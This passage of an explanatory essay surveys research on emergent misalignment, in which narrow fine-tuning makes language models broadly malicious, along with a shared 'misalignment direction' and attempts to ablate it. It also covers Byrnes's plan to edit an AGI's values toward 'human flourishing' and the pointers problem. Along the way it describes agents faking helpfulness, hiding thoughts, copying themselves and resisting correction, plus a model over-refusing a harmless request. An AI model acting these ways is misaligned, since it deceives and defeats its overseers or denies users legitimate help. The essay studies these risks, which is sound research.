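Ablation made the misaligned models behave well again. A vector taken from one model also worked on models fine-tuned on different data. Soligo and colleagues report cosine similarities above 0.8 between the vectors from different models. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014 in absolute value, so this similarity is not due to chance. The vectors can still be up to 37 degrees apart.

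Some of the attention heads behind the direction are shared too. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on the medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one such head would be below one in a thousand. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. The test used only nine prompts, but replacing the output of random sets of heads from the same layers had less effect in every case.

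### How far the sharing goes

All three of those datasets consist of bad advice given to people who asked for advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from more varied data. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, close to the earlier result. The directions for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04, so they were almost perpendicular.

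Ablation confirmed the difference. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

Drake and Eberstadt found another reason to be careful with the high cosines. A model's hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, and two vectors can look alike merely because both have large components along the directions that vary most. Suppose a network's first activation typically varies by 10 and its second by 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Dividing each coordinate by its usual variation, a correction called whitening, turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. In Qwen2.5-32B, whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

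The largest whitened cosine between directions from their four datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and medical advice, the pair that was almost perpendicular in Olmo, whereas directions from repeated training runs on the same insecure code had whitened cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that each dataset has a largely distinct direction and that these directions overlap unevenly. "The same direction" therefore fairly describes models trained on similar bad advice, but it overstates the similarity across all the data that cause the effect.

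The training also makes a model behave worse on some questions than on others, which a single switch from good to evil would not do. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the training examples in the original model's representation space. The fine-tuned model gave worse answers to nearer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness over 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

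### Why training prefers general badness

Soligo's team tested whether a model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, their model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and bad advice on about 60% of medical ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not limit the bad behavior to medical questions. General misalignment appeared even when only a sixth of the data was bad, and with smaller shares of bad data the model barely learned to give bad medical advice either.

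They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad medical advice}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first term is the *loss*, which training lowers. It measures how improbable the training answers are under the model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Trained this way, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The narrow solution also has its own linear representation.

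So the narrow solution exists, but training doesn't settle on it without help. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution has a lower loss on the medical examples themselves, and it gets there with a smaller change to the model's weights. It is also more stable. They disturbed each set of learned weights $x$ by mixing in a perpendicular one $y$,

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon\, y$$

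and the narrow solution's loss rose faster as $\varepsilon$ grew. When they took a narrowly bad model, removed the penalty and went on training, it drifted back to general badness.

Being bad at everything helps a model to be bad at medicine. One of the researchers suggested a hypothesis to explain this. The narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and rare mistakes can greatly increase the loss. For an answer to which the model gives probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$. Suppose the narrow model misclassifies one medical question in twenty as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01, but gives it 0.99 on the rest. Its average probability is 0.94 and its average loss is 0.24. A model that is always bad and gives every bad answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.11.

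It also assumes that the model already has a concept covering harmful prescriptions, sexism and praise for AI rule. One reader guessed that the people and characters in the training text tend to do all such things or none of them. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of stability and efficiency have little theory behind them, and that they have not tested whether the measures predict how other models will generalise.

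### Moving the direction to another model

A direction computed from a misaligned model might only describe what the training did to that model. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model and added it to a second model that shared only the original pretraining with the first. Misaligned answers rose to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for a random vector of the same length. On 20 questions not used to compute the direction, the rates were 6.3% and 3.4%. These effects are small, but they show that the direction can cause misbehaviour in a model that never had the harmful training.

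Drake and Eberstadt found that a second vector also caused broad misbehaviour. They built it without using any misaligned model, by a published method that compares a model's activations when it is told to be evil and when it is told to be kind. Its cosine with the first vector was only 0.35 to 0.55. In Qwen's ordinary chat model, the second vector raised misaligned answers to 11.5%, while the first, at the same strength, produced none in 800. A vector's ability to make a model act badly is therefore poor evidence that it is the model's single concept of badness.

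They also asked when training makes use of the direction. One factor is how much of the model the training can change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The cheaper method, LoRA, freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction,

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices whose width, the *rank*, limits how complicated the correction can be. On insecure code, LoRA led to 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning to 0.3%. Raising the rank from 1 to 64 lowered the rate from 10.4% to 1.3%. But bad medical advice caused misalignment with either method, at rates of 21% to 29%.

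Drake and Eberstadt propose that insecure code is far from the model's general badness. In their account, full fine-tuning can teach the model the coding habit separately, but a small correction can't, so it relies on a tendency the model already has. They suggest that bad medical advice is close enough to general badness that training on it makes the model broadly bad either way. Their direct measurements of distance were too weak to confirm this explanation.

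The account matters to anyone hoping to prevent bad behaviour by blocking a direction. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-32B under three interventions, and under the same interventions applied to a random direction.

| Intervention | Training data | No intervention | Misalignment direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction while the model answers | Bad medical advice | 21% | 10% | 22% |
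| Remove the direction during training | Insecure code | 4.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Push away from the direction during training | Bad medical advice | 19% | 28% | 12% |

The last intervention backfired, and it did so more severely in a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, where it raised the rate from 24% to 50%. Drake and Eberstadt think that the direction is part of how the model learns to give bad medical advice, so when something pushes the model away from it, training moves the model further along it to compensate. With insecure code, the direction is only a shortcut, and the model can learn the task without it. Describing the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise worked better than any of these interventions and cut the rate from 4.8% to zero, much as in Betley's control experiment. All of these results come from one family of models, and in one of five training runs, LoRA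 on insecure code did not misalign the chat model at all.

### A hopeful reading and a reply

When Betley's results appeared, Yudkowsky called them "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes his reaction in full. Yudkowsky thought the results suggested that the model has a "central good-evil discriminator", and that many kinds of good things, including secure code, had become entangled in one central preference. If so, training a model to behave well in a few ways will improve it in many others. Yudkowsky hoped this would let people get more useful work out of AI systems before any of them turned against their developers.

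Yudkowsky added that the result "doesn't change the final equilibrium", because a superintelligent system would have separated its goals from the rest of its thinking, and he warned against making too much of small hopeful signs. An immediate drawback was that an AI trained not to improve itself might turn broadly bad if it did so anyway. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind thought the result was bad news on balance, because it revealed a strong side effect of training that nobody had known to look for.

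Some later measurements fit the idea of entangled virtues. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) computed directions for seven traits in several models. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility tended to point the same way, and away from the directions for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The pattern was clearest in Google's Gemma and weakest in Qwen.

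Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superintelligence. On its website, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they still count the finding as minor good news, but give two reasons why it matters little for a superintelligence. First, they doubt that the direction represents real goodness. It might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. Second, they argue that an AI can have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it.

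### Bad taste as a test

An experiment from August 2025 bears on the first reason. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff noticed that misaligned models tend to like unpopular art and music, and tested whether training a model to express unpopular tastes would also make it misaligned. In each training example, a user asks an open question about taste and the model says it likes something most people dislike, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. The examples contain nothing harmful, and the model never disobeys the user in them.

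After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from Betley's study. Training on popular tastes had a much weaker effect, so the cause was the unpopularity of the tastes rather than the habit of expressing them. Unpopular tastes had the effect even when the model stated them mildly and explained them at length. This is hard to reconcile with Betley's conclusion that the data must show malicious intent to have this effect. Li and colleagues later found that in Qwen2.5-32B, the misalignment directions from unpopular tastes and from bad medical advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.80.

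This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, though how strongly depends on the cause. The direction may track disapproval in general, so that recorder solos and poisonous prescriptions both count as things people object to. Or the model may be inferring what kind of person would say such things. Someone who announces an awful taste without embarrassment may be trying to provoke people, and such a person might also praise a dictator. Under this second explanation, the model could have a good concept of evil and treat bad taste as evidence of it.

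One reader of Woodruff's study proposed a test, using unpopular but harmless views, that would help to show whether a misaligned model's guiding idea is unpopularity or harm. When asked for such views, Claude criticised the advice to follow your passion when choosing a career. A misaligned model that still criticised this advice would seem to be guided by unpopularity, while one that began to recommend it would seem to be guided by harm.

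Neither reading makes the direction a safe guide to goodness. Mowshowitz thinks the models have become *antinormative*, meaning that they do whatever looks worst, and points out that what seems moral can differ from what is. For example, people's intuitions tend to condemn trade and profit, which Mowshowitz thinks do a great deal of good. An agent that steered by the opposite of antinormativity would do what looks best, so it would go most wrong where respectable opinion is mistaken. Whether errors of that size would ruin the outcome depends on how fragile value is.

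The experiments also explore only one end of the axis. Ablation sets a model's score on the misalignment direction to zero, which returns a fine-tuned model to something like normal behaviour. This is not evidence that pushing a normal model far in the opposite direction would make it wiser or kinder. It could just as well make the model refuse ordinary requests. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an older Llama model that refused to explain how to gut a fish, on the grounds that the activity was unethical.

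### Having a concept and acting on it

Their second reason is that an AI's concept of goodness may not determine how it acts. They write that light tuning can make today's models profess either virtue or vice, and that the mechanism selecting which character a model plays is what matters. They give the example of ChatGPT, which said that people should not encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encouraged such delusions itself.

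Emergent misalignment is an example of this. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples changes how the model acts, although it presumably knows as much about right and wrong as it did before. Drake and Eberstadt could also read the misalignment direction in the base model, before instruction tuning. Later training determined whether the assistant would act on that representation.

Yet the direction does affect behaviour: adding it made models misbehave, and removing it halved the medical model's misbehaviour. In a system that produces text by imitating characters, representing a villain may be more closely tied to behaving like one than it is in a person who reads crime novels. But transplanting the direction into Qwen's ordinary chat model had almost no effect, and half of the medical model's misbehaviour remained after ablation. Neither experiment gave a model a stable aim that it made plans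 to achieve.

### One direction for "elephant"

A different argument starts from how *few* directions are involved. In 2026, the essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argued that human values can be learned only if a small number of underlying quantities determine them. It relies on a result by Abbeel and Ng about a learner that infers an expert's goals by watching the expert act. If the goal is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, the number of demonstrations that suffices is

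$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\left(\epsilon(1-\gamma)\right)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error allowed, $\delta$ is the chance of failure, and $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the expert plans. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and plans about 100 steps long ($\gamma = 0.99$), the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for a thousand features and about 120 million for ten. That many demonstrations is enough, but a learner might need fewer, so the formula can't show that complicated values are impossible to learn.

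One commenter offered emergent misalignment as further evidence that values are simple. The commenter argued that if one or a few directions control everything from bad code to praise for Hitler, a tiny subspace must underlie the model's understanding of morality.

Another commenter replied that this confuses a concept with a reading on a scale. A model probably has one direction, or very few, for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants with a single number to an alien who had never heard of them. The direction measures how strongly the model's current thoughts involve elephants. The model's knowledge of trunks, herds and ivory is stored elsewhere in its weights, and without that knowledge the reading has no meaning. A direction for goodness likewise depends on everything the model has already learned about goodness. We can therefore infer little from the number of directions about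 how many examples a mind would need to learn the concept from scratch.

The first commenter accepted most of this but made the claim about the model's weights instead. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in eight gigabytes along with all its other knowledge, so a decent approximation of goodness must take up less than that. This upper limit is valid but very loose, since eight gigabytes could hold the text of thousands of books. The commenter also expected fewer than ten directions to account for most of the variation in how people judge actions, with the one from emergent misalignment as the first. The separate directions for care, fairness and other moral concerns, described earlier, are consistent with there being several, but they don't establish how many would be enough.

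The reply about elephants holds up, but a direction still has a more modest use. Once a model has learned a concept, a direction can pick it out with little information, like the telephone number in *Natural language alignment*. For a model of the size that Soligo's team used, the whole vector takes up about ten kilobytes. Because the model already has the concept, a few thousand examples can change its character, though they could never have taught it what character is. But the direction may not pick out the intended concept, and Woodruff's experiment gives reason to doubt that it picks out goodness. Drake and Eberstadt could move their vector from one model to another because both models came from the same pretraining. In a model trained separately from the start, the same numbers would pick out nothing in particular.

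## Attaching value to the concept "human flourishing"

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes describes how engineers might give a different kind of AI the lasting aim that steering and fine-tuning did not give language models. He proposes finding the pattern that stands for "human flourishing" in an agent's world-model, then editing its value function so that thoughts containing the pattern score very highly.

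Nobody has built such an agent. Byrnes expects researchers to eventually create AI that has a separate value function and learns much as a human brain does over a lifetime. Today's chatbots have no separate value function to edit. In *My AGI safety research*, a review written at the end of 2025, Byrnes guessed that language models would level off before reaching AGI, but acknowledged that they had not leveled off yet. They have continued to improve since then.

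Byrnes meant the word "mediocre" in the title seriously, aiming for a future much better than today's world but not the best possible one. Byrnes wrote of the plan, "I don't know whether this would lead to a good future or not". Some colleagues were less hopeful. Byrnes understood Soares to be at least 90% confident that an attempt to give a powerful AI a particular goal would not come close to succeeding.

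### Learning to love the moon

Byrnes explains the idea with an analogy. Suppose the person you admire most tells you that the moon is wonderful, and this impresses you overwhelmingly. Afterwards you spend more time gazing at the moon, collect moon-themed trading cards and perhaps volunteer for a lunar mission. You know hardly anything new about the moon, but its *valence* (psychologists' word for how good or bad something seems) has changed. In Byrnes's rough account, the brain's cortex produces thoughts and the basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures, assign valences to them.

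Why would liking the moon make you like the trading cards? As a simple model, Byrnes assumes that a thought is made of parts and that its value is a weighted average of theirs:

$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i w_i\,v_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of part $i$, and $w_i$ is how much of the thought that part makes up. Suppose you are thinking of hanging up a moon poster, with a weight of 0.5 on the moon, 0.3 on having a poster on the wall and 0.2 on a white circle against black. If having a poster is worth 1 to you and the other parts are worth 0, the whole thought is worth 0.3, and you would rather have dinner with a friend, which is worth 4. If the value of the moon then rises to 10, the thought is worth 5.3, and you would rather hang up the poster.

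The weights depend on how you think about the poster. If you see it mainly as decoration, with a weight of 0.1 on the moon and 0.7 on the poster, it scores only 1.7 and you go to dinner after all. So in this model the score measures how much of a thought is *about* the moon, not how much good the plan would do the moon.

A supervillain's plan to blow up the moon shows the difference, because the moon is a large part of that thought too. Byrnes suggests that the thought has two steps, the moon present and then the moon absent, and that its valence depends on the change between them. If the first step is worth 5 and the second is worth 0, the change is −5. This resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train value functions. There, the learning signal depends on how the predicted value changes from one step to the next. Byrnes was still unsure of the details.

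Byrnes doesn't expect a clever agent to reason its way out of feeling that the moon is good, even though, strictly speaking, it makes little sense to call the moon good, since it is neither an action nor a state of affairs that someone could bring about. If somebody tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you can keep asking why, but no answer will move you unless it ends in something that already seems good or bad to you. An agent reflecting on its values likewise judges each step with the value function it has.

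### Making the edit

Byrnes would first train the agent for ability alone, until it could plan and had a basic understanding of the world. If it had encountered a lot of human language by then, it would have some concept of human flourishing, because it would need one to understand people who used the phrase. To find the concept, the engineers could let the agent watch YouTube videos and record which of its artificial neurons fired when somebody said "human flourishing". In an earlier discussion, Byrnes had suggested that people label the videos second by second, marking both good examples of flourishing and uses of the phrase. A predictor trained on those labels would then score the agent's thoughts.

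Next, the engineers would study when the candidate pattern was active and what it connected to. If it seemed to be the right one, they would set its value extremely high and perhaps set every other value to zero. *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, an essay by Herd, describes the same operation as evoking representations in the part of the agent that learns about the world and setting the weights from there to the part that scores those representations.

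An agent with an edited value function would look for plans that involve flourishing and prefer them when it found them, whereas an agent merely steered toward flourishing would think about it whether or not it liked the idea. Leaving the world-model alone also matters, because if the engineers forced the pattern into the agent's predictions, it might come to believe that everybody was already flourishing.

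### The words, the picture and the thing itself

Neurons that fire when a character says "human flourishing" may represent a person saying those words, or saying them in a YouTube video, rather than flourishing itself. Byrnes conceded this and relied on the interpretability check to catch the mistake. Engineers could, for example, show the agent a silent film of a thriving village and a video of a swindler repeating the phrase. If the neurons responded only to the swindler, they would be tracking the words.

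That test can't distinguish flourishing from pictures of it, because everything on a screen is a picture. Byrnes thought it particularly important for the agent to regard the real world, but not the videos, as real. This might require some training in a robot body, which could put a careful developer at a disadvantage against competitors who skipped it.

Byrnes argued that if the engineers picked the right concept, the agent would not want to deceive itself about it. Someone who loves the moon would refuse an operation that made them believe the moon was a paper circle taped to the ceiling. They would judge the operation by their present values, and it does nothing for the moon. An agent that valued flourishing would likewise reject a plan to make itself believe, falsely, that people were flourishing.

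A reader replied that the same mechanism protects mistaken values. Someone who takes the paper circle for the moon has a reason to resist correction, since the paper is much easier to protect than a rock in space. The reader saw this in people who say they value peace and harmony, avoid every argument, and won't accept that this makes their conflicts harder to resolve. Byrnes answered that valuing the wrong concept is a different failure from sacrificing long-term preferences to short-term ones or pursuing a good aim in ignorance. He doubted that valuing the wrong concept has a real human analogy, because there is no engineer whose intentions determine what a person *should* have valued.

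The reader's point about resistance still applies. If the engineers give the agent the wrong concept, it will have as much reason to defend that concept as it would the right one. The engineers would need to find the mistake before the edit, or while the agent was still too weak to prevent a second edit.

### Why this phrase

Byrnes used "human flourishing" as an example and regards the best target as an open question. The target need not be a single concept. But the reasons for preferring "human flourishing" to two well-known alternatives show what kinds of concept the method can handle.

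One alternative is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Byrnes can recognise plausible situations of people flourishing, but has no idea what a world that satisfied everyone's extrapolated wishes would look like. In Byrnes's mind, the things most similar to this concept are philosophical blog posts and thought experiments. An agent that scored plans by how well they matched this concept would have very little to compare them with.

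Byrnes had a related objection to a reader's proposal that the agent should increase the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. That might be a better goal, but it is a chain of several thoughts, and the edit can only assign a value to a concept that the world-model treats as one unit.

The other alternative is "I am being corrigible and helpful", but Byrnes sees a difficulty with it that he calls the *first-person problem*. To find the neurons for that thought, the engineers would have to catch the agent being sincerely helpful. They couldn't judge its sincerity from its actions, because an agent pretending to be helpful to gain trust would act the same way. Videos of other people being helpful might lead the engineers only to the concept of *somebody* being helpful, and an agent that valued this could be content to watch others help. Flourishing is easier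 to locate because the agent can observe it in other people.

Byrnes notes that good enough interpretability would remove the difficulty. Herd prefers a goal like doing what people mean and checking with them, and suggests telling the agent to think about doing what it is told, then strengthening whatever that thought activates. An agent that isn't obedient may still be able to imagine sincere obedience, but the engineers would have to establish from its activations that it was imagining this and not a convincing performance.

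Byrnes also doubted that a docile helper was the right thing to aim for. Others had objected that such a helper would either change its own goals on reflection or not be very capable, but Byrnes mostly rejected that argument.

### Living with the new value

Byrnes thought the agent might stop people from turning themselves into something superficially different, because "transhuman flourishing" is a poorer match for the concept "human flourishing". He expected many other problems of the same sort.

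Setting everything else to zero would also make the agent incompetent. It would see no value in recharging its battery unless it reasoned that a full battery would let it go on helping people. An agent that knew everything could reason this way each time, but a real one can't work out the purpose of every small step, so it needs to like useful steps directly. Byrnes thinks the brain can learn to do this. If keeping a to-do list repeatedly leads to something valued, the list acquires some value of its own. The engineers might therefore let the agent's old values fade gradually while it learned new ones derived from flourishing.

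But nothing in the agent's code would mark the new values as mere means. On reflection, the agent might decide to pursue them even if that harms people. Byrnes replied that a means inherits less value than the end it serves, so flourishing should remain the highest value.

Under the weighted average, valuing flourishing most may not be enough. Suppose flourishing is worth 100 and a reliable power supply has come to be worth 80. A plan for a power station, with a weight of 0.9 on power and 0.1 on flourishing, scores 82. A plan to improve a school, with 0.3 on flourishing and 0.7 on neutral details such as timetables, scores 30, so the agent builds the power station. Byrnes hoped only that the agent's good feeling toward flourishing would not be crushed entirely.

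Timing is also a problem, because the engineers must wait until the agent understands flourishing but act before it is willing and able to hide its thoughts, copy itself elsewhere or otherwise interfere. Byrnes hoped that understanding would come long before the danger. Keeping the agent isolated might help, as might a first stage of training in which it only watches and predicts. Language models support this hope somewhat, since they learn from text before anyone trains them to act. Herd adds that the engineers could probably make several attempts on an agent with less than human ability. The drawback of an early edit is that it attaches the value to whatever understanding the agent has at that point.

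### When the concept comes apart

The agent's understanding of "human flourishing" will change. The concept combines associations such as health, freedom, pleasure, friendship and achievement, which tend to go together in the situations people have written about. New technology could separate them. For example, a drug might make everyone content and healthy while removing any wish to achieve things, and an agent that had learned the concept from today's examples would have to decide which associations mattered. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that the plan gives people no control over how the agent would decide, and that they could only hope it decided well.

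In 2025 Byrnes described several possible outcomes. The agent might form a preference more or less at random. It might dislike every option and do nothing. Or it might replace its confused old concept with clearer new ones that start with no value attached, which would leave it indifferent to the matter.

Byrnes also warned of an illusion that makes the problem look easier than it is. "Flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they imagine it from different angles, notice how they feel about it, and apply the word if it seems good to them. The concept appears to extend smoothly to any situation because people draw on all their moral reactions when they apply it. The edited agent would have the associations without these reactions, so Byrnes expects some of its mistakes to look surprisingly blatant to us.

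### Selecting a goal that the AI already understands

Herd places Byrnes's plan in a wider class called *goals selected from learned knowledge*, in which an AI learns its concepts by whatever method works best and people then select one as its goal. The class also includes proposals to find the part of a network that searches for plans and give it a new target, and proposals to give a language-model agent its goal in plain English, much as Steiner imagined.

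Herd illustrates the appeal of Byrnes's plan by imagining trying to convey "kindness" to an alien with whom you share no language. You could show it many scenes of people helping people and animals, but it might conclude that you meant something like charity, and think poorly of charity. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it was thinking of kindness and then signal "that!". Training by reward is like showing the scenes, and Byrnes's plan is like reading the alien's mind.

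Herd expects concepts selected in this way to apply better in new situations than goals built up from rewards, partly because an AI learns more from prediction than from rewards. A system that predicts the next frame of a video can check its guess against every pixel, whereas a reward is a single number for how well things went. Selecting a goal should also add little to the cost of building the agent. But mind-reading has the same weakness as the YouTube method. An alien that is thinking of kindness is also thinking of the people in the scene, so saying "that!" doesn't specify which thought you mean.

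One reader objected that training by reward may also select among learned concepts. A language model already has many ideas and characters from its training text, and rewarding certain answers may mostly determine which of them it draws on. Herd accepted this and wondered whether "explicit goal selection" would have been a better name, since nobody has spelled out the goals that rewards select. Emergent misalignment fits the objection, since narrow training seems to have activated a general badness that the models had already learned.

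If the reader is right, the advantage of Byrnes's approach is that people choose the concept deliberately and can examine it beforehand. The size of that advantage depends on how well they can interpret the network, and the earlier experiments give mixed evidence about how well they can.

### Writing the values down

Companies that build chatbots name values differently, by writing them in a document and training the model to follow it. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, a language model picks the answers that better fit written principles, and reinforcement learning then makes such answers more likely.

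Herd considers this a partial member of the class. The principles are in ordinary language, so they rely on the meanings the model has already learned for words like "honest", but training applies them by rewarding the model's answers. Nobody has to locate a pattern for honesty or set its value by hand.

Unlike an edit to one concept, a document also lets its writers explain what they mean by a word, give examples, and say what should happen when freedom conflicts with health. People outside the company can read it and object. But this kind of training rewards what the model writes, and a judge who sees only the answers can't tell a model that holds the values from one that has learned to produce the right text. The first-person problem affects constitutions as much as it affects Byrnes's plan.

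Language models trained in this way extend moral ideas to unfamiliar cases better than Byrnes's warning might suggest. One reader of the 2025 argument guessed that if Byrnes spent a day thinking about how good a possible future would be, his opinion would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's. Another reader would rather have a being with Claude's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen human.

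Byrnes replied to the second reader that current language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating people. He expects this to change as reinforcement learning shapes more of their behavior, and he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to learn by imitation in that sense at all. So the disagreement is more about whether the most powerful future systems will have learned the concept of flourishing from people, as Claude did, than about whether a network can extend that concept.

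### Byrnes's later doubts

By the end of 2025 Byrnes had become more pessimistic about the plan. *My AGI safety research* compares it with another approach, which shapes the agent's rewards, using human social instincts such as compassion as a model, and lets its desires develop from them. Byrnes thought both had severe problems and might not be fixable. The main worry about editing desires was that the agent would keep learning in a changing world after the edit. Byrnes also said the whole thing felt like "a hacky mess", and was uneasy about creating a mind whose motivation would be unlike that of any person or animal.

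In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes is now "much more pessimistic" about this approach than about the one based on social instincts, which has become his main subject. He still has ideas for making a brain-like AGI pursue certain targets single-mindedly, but thinks the targets have to be simple concepts, concrete things, people's feelings, or matters that someone can check immediately. He doesn't know how to make such an AGI pursue a complicated description in ordinary language, such as a constitution, however well it understands the text.

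The essay also describes a dilemma that applies to both approaches. If people keep correcting an agent's sense of good and bad with new labelled examples, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant, and the agent will pursue the labels. If people stop at some point, the agent's values stay attached to concepts whose meaning shifts as it learns. The 2023 plan makes only one edit, so it falls under the second case.

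Byrnes finds both courses intuitively unacceptable, but points out that human societies would face the same choice even if AGI were impossible. If forced to choose, he would mostly keep correcting, as people already do with one another. His favourite plan is now to build an AGI that takes pride in finding the truth and telling people about it, even when they would rather not hear it, and to let it help work out what to do next. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but adds that the others he can think of seem worse.

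## Finding the same concept in a mind that thinks differently

Byrnes's plan needs an agent whose world-model contains a concept close to what people mean by "human flourishing". An AI that describes the world in quite different terms might have no such concept. Since 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth has studied when two minds that model the same world will share a concept, and how to match one mind's concepts to the other's.

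### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures from different possible worlds and asking him to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a remote country. The pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world about as highly as one without the genocide. He ranks a few other worlds low because he notices mass graves in a news broadcast. The AI may conclude that he prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

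The obvious remedy is for the AI to pursue what people care about instead of their impressions of it. But people mostly care about *latent variables*, the things in a model that it infers and does not observe. Our eyes receive light, from which we infer trees, cars and other people's moods. Write $Z$ for the latent variables in a person's world-model $M_H$, and $u(Z)$ for how good the person would consider each state of them. An AI that wants to help should then choose the action

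$$a^{*} = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,u(Z) \mid a,\ M_H\,\right]$$

The expectation has to use the person's model, because that is where $Z$ has its meaning. But that model may be badly wrong, or may leave out things the AI can do. A premodern thinker, for example, could not have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering. If the AI uses its own, better model, that model may contain nothing that matches $Z$. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If the AI's model contains no ghosts, the AI has no ghost happiness to improve.

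The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Some of a person's latent variables, such as ghosts, correspond to nothing. In 2020 Wentworth considered the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

Watching what people do would not solve the problem. You may care about the happiness of strangers you will never meet, but if nothing you do affects them, no one can tell from your choices how much you care.

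### Several problems in one

Readers interpreted Wentworth's essay in different ways, and in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski separated the problems they had conflated. People can't evaluate a whole world, so it is unclear how they would judge one if they could. Engineers also can't write out human values in full, so they need a short specification that leads an AI to learn them. Another problem is that many combinations of values and beliefs fit the same behaviour. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that preferring simple explanations doesn't remove this ambiguity, since a simple explanation can attribute to a person the exact opposite of their values. Finally, an AI that aims to satisfy human values may find it easier to change those values.

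Demski thinks Wentworth was mainly describing another problem, *ontology mismatch*. An AI could know exactly what people value and still not know how to act on it, because those values refer to things missing from the AI's description of the world.

Demski uses depression as an example. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a single hidden condition behind many symptoms. An AI that modeled all the problems and the links between them, but had no variable for depression, could in principle treat people better than any doctor. But if its goal is to end depression, it has to find a substitute for the missing variable. One bad substitute would be people's belief that they had recovered.

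Wentworth had suggested looking for the most faithful translation between the two descriptions. Demski thought this was nearly right, but that if there is no good translation, an AI should recognise this instead of using the least bad one. He would rather have people judge whose estimates to trust. A patient can believe that an eminent psychiatrist understands depression better than the patient does, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. Likewise, he thought an AI should work from the model that people believe, by their own standards, tracks what they care about. This doesn't require matching variables, but it depends on people being able to tell a trustworthy AI from a merely persuasive one.

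Demski imagines a society that explains honesty, diligence and the ban on murdering relatives by the wishes of ancestral ghosts. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep the values and drop the explanation, give up every value that depended on it, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. They might also distrust their own first reaction. An AI could not learn from any translation of the word "ghost" which of these courses to help them take.

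### When an observer misjudges a person's concepts

Even a simpler mismatch can lead an observer to misjudge what someone wants. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is. An observer who knows about bike lanes, and assumes that everybody else does too, might conclude that this person wants a bicycle to hit them.

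The usual way to infer goals from behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which asks what rewards $R$ would make a person's path $\zeta$ sensible, given how the world really works. Rane and colleagues also infer how the person *thinks* the world works, written $\tilde{T}$:

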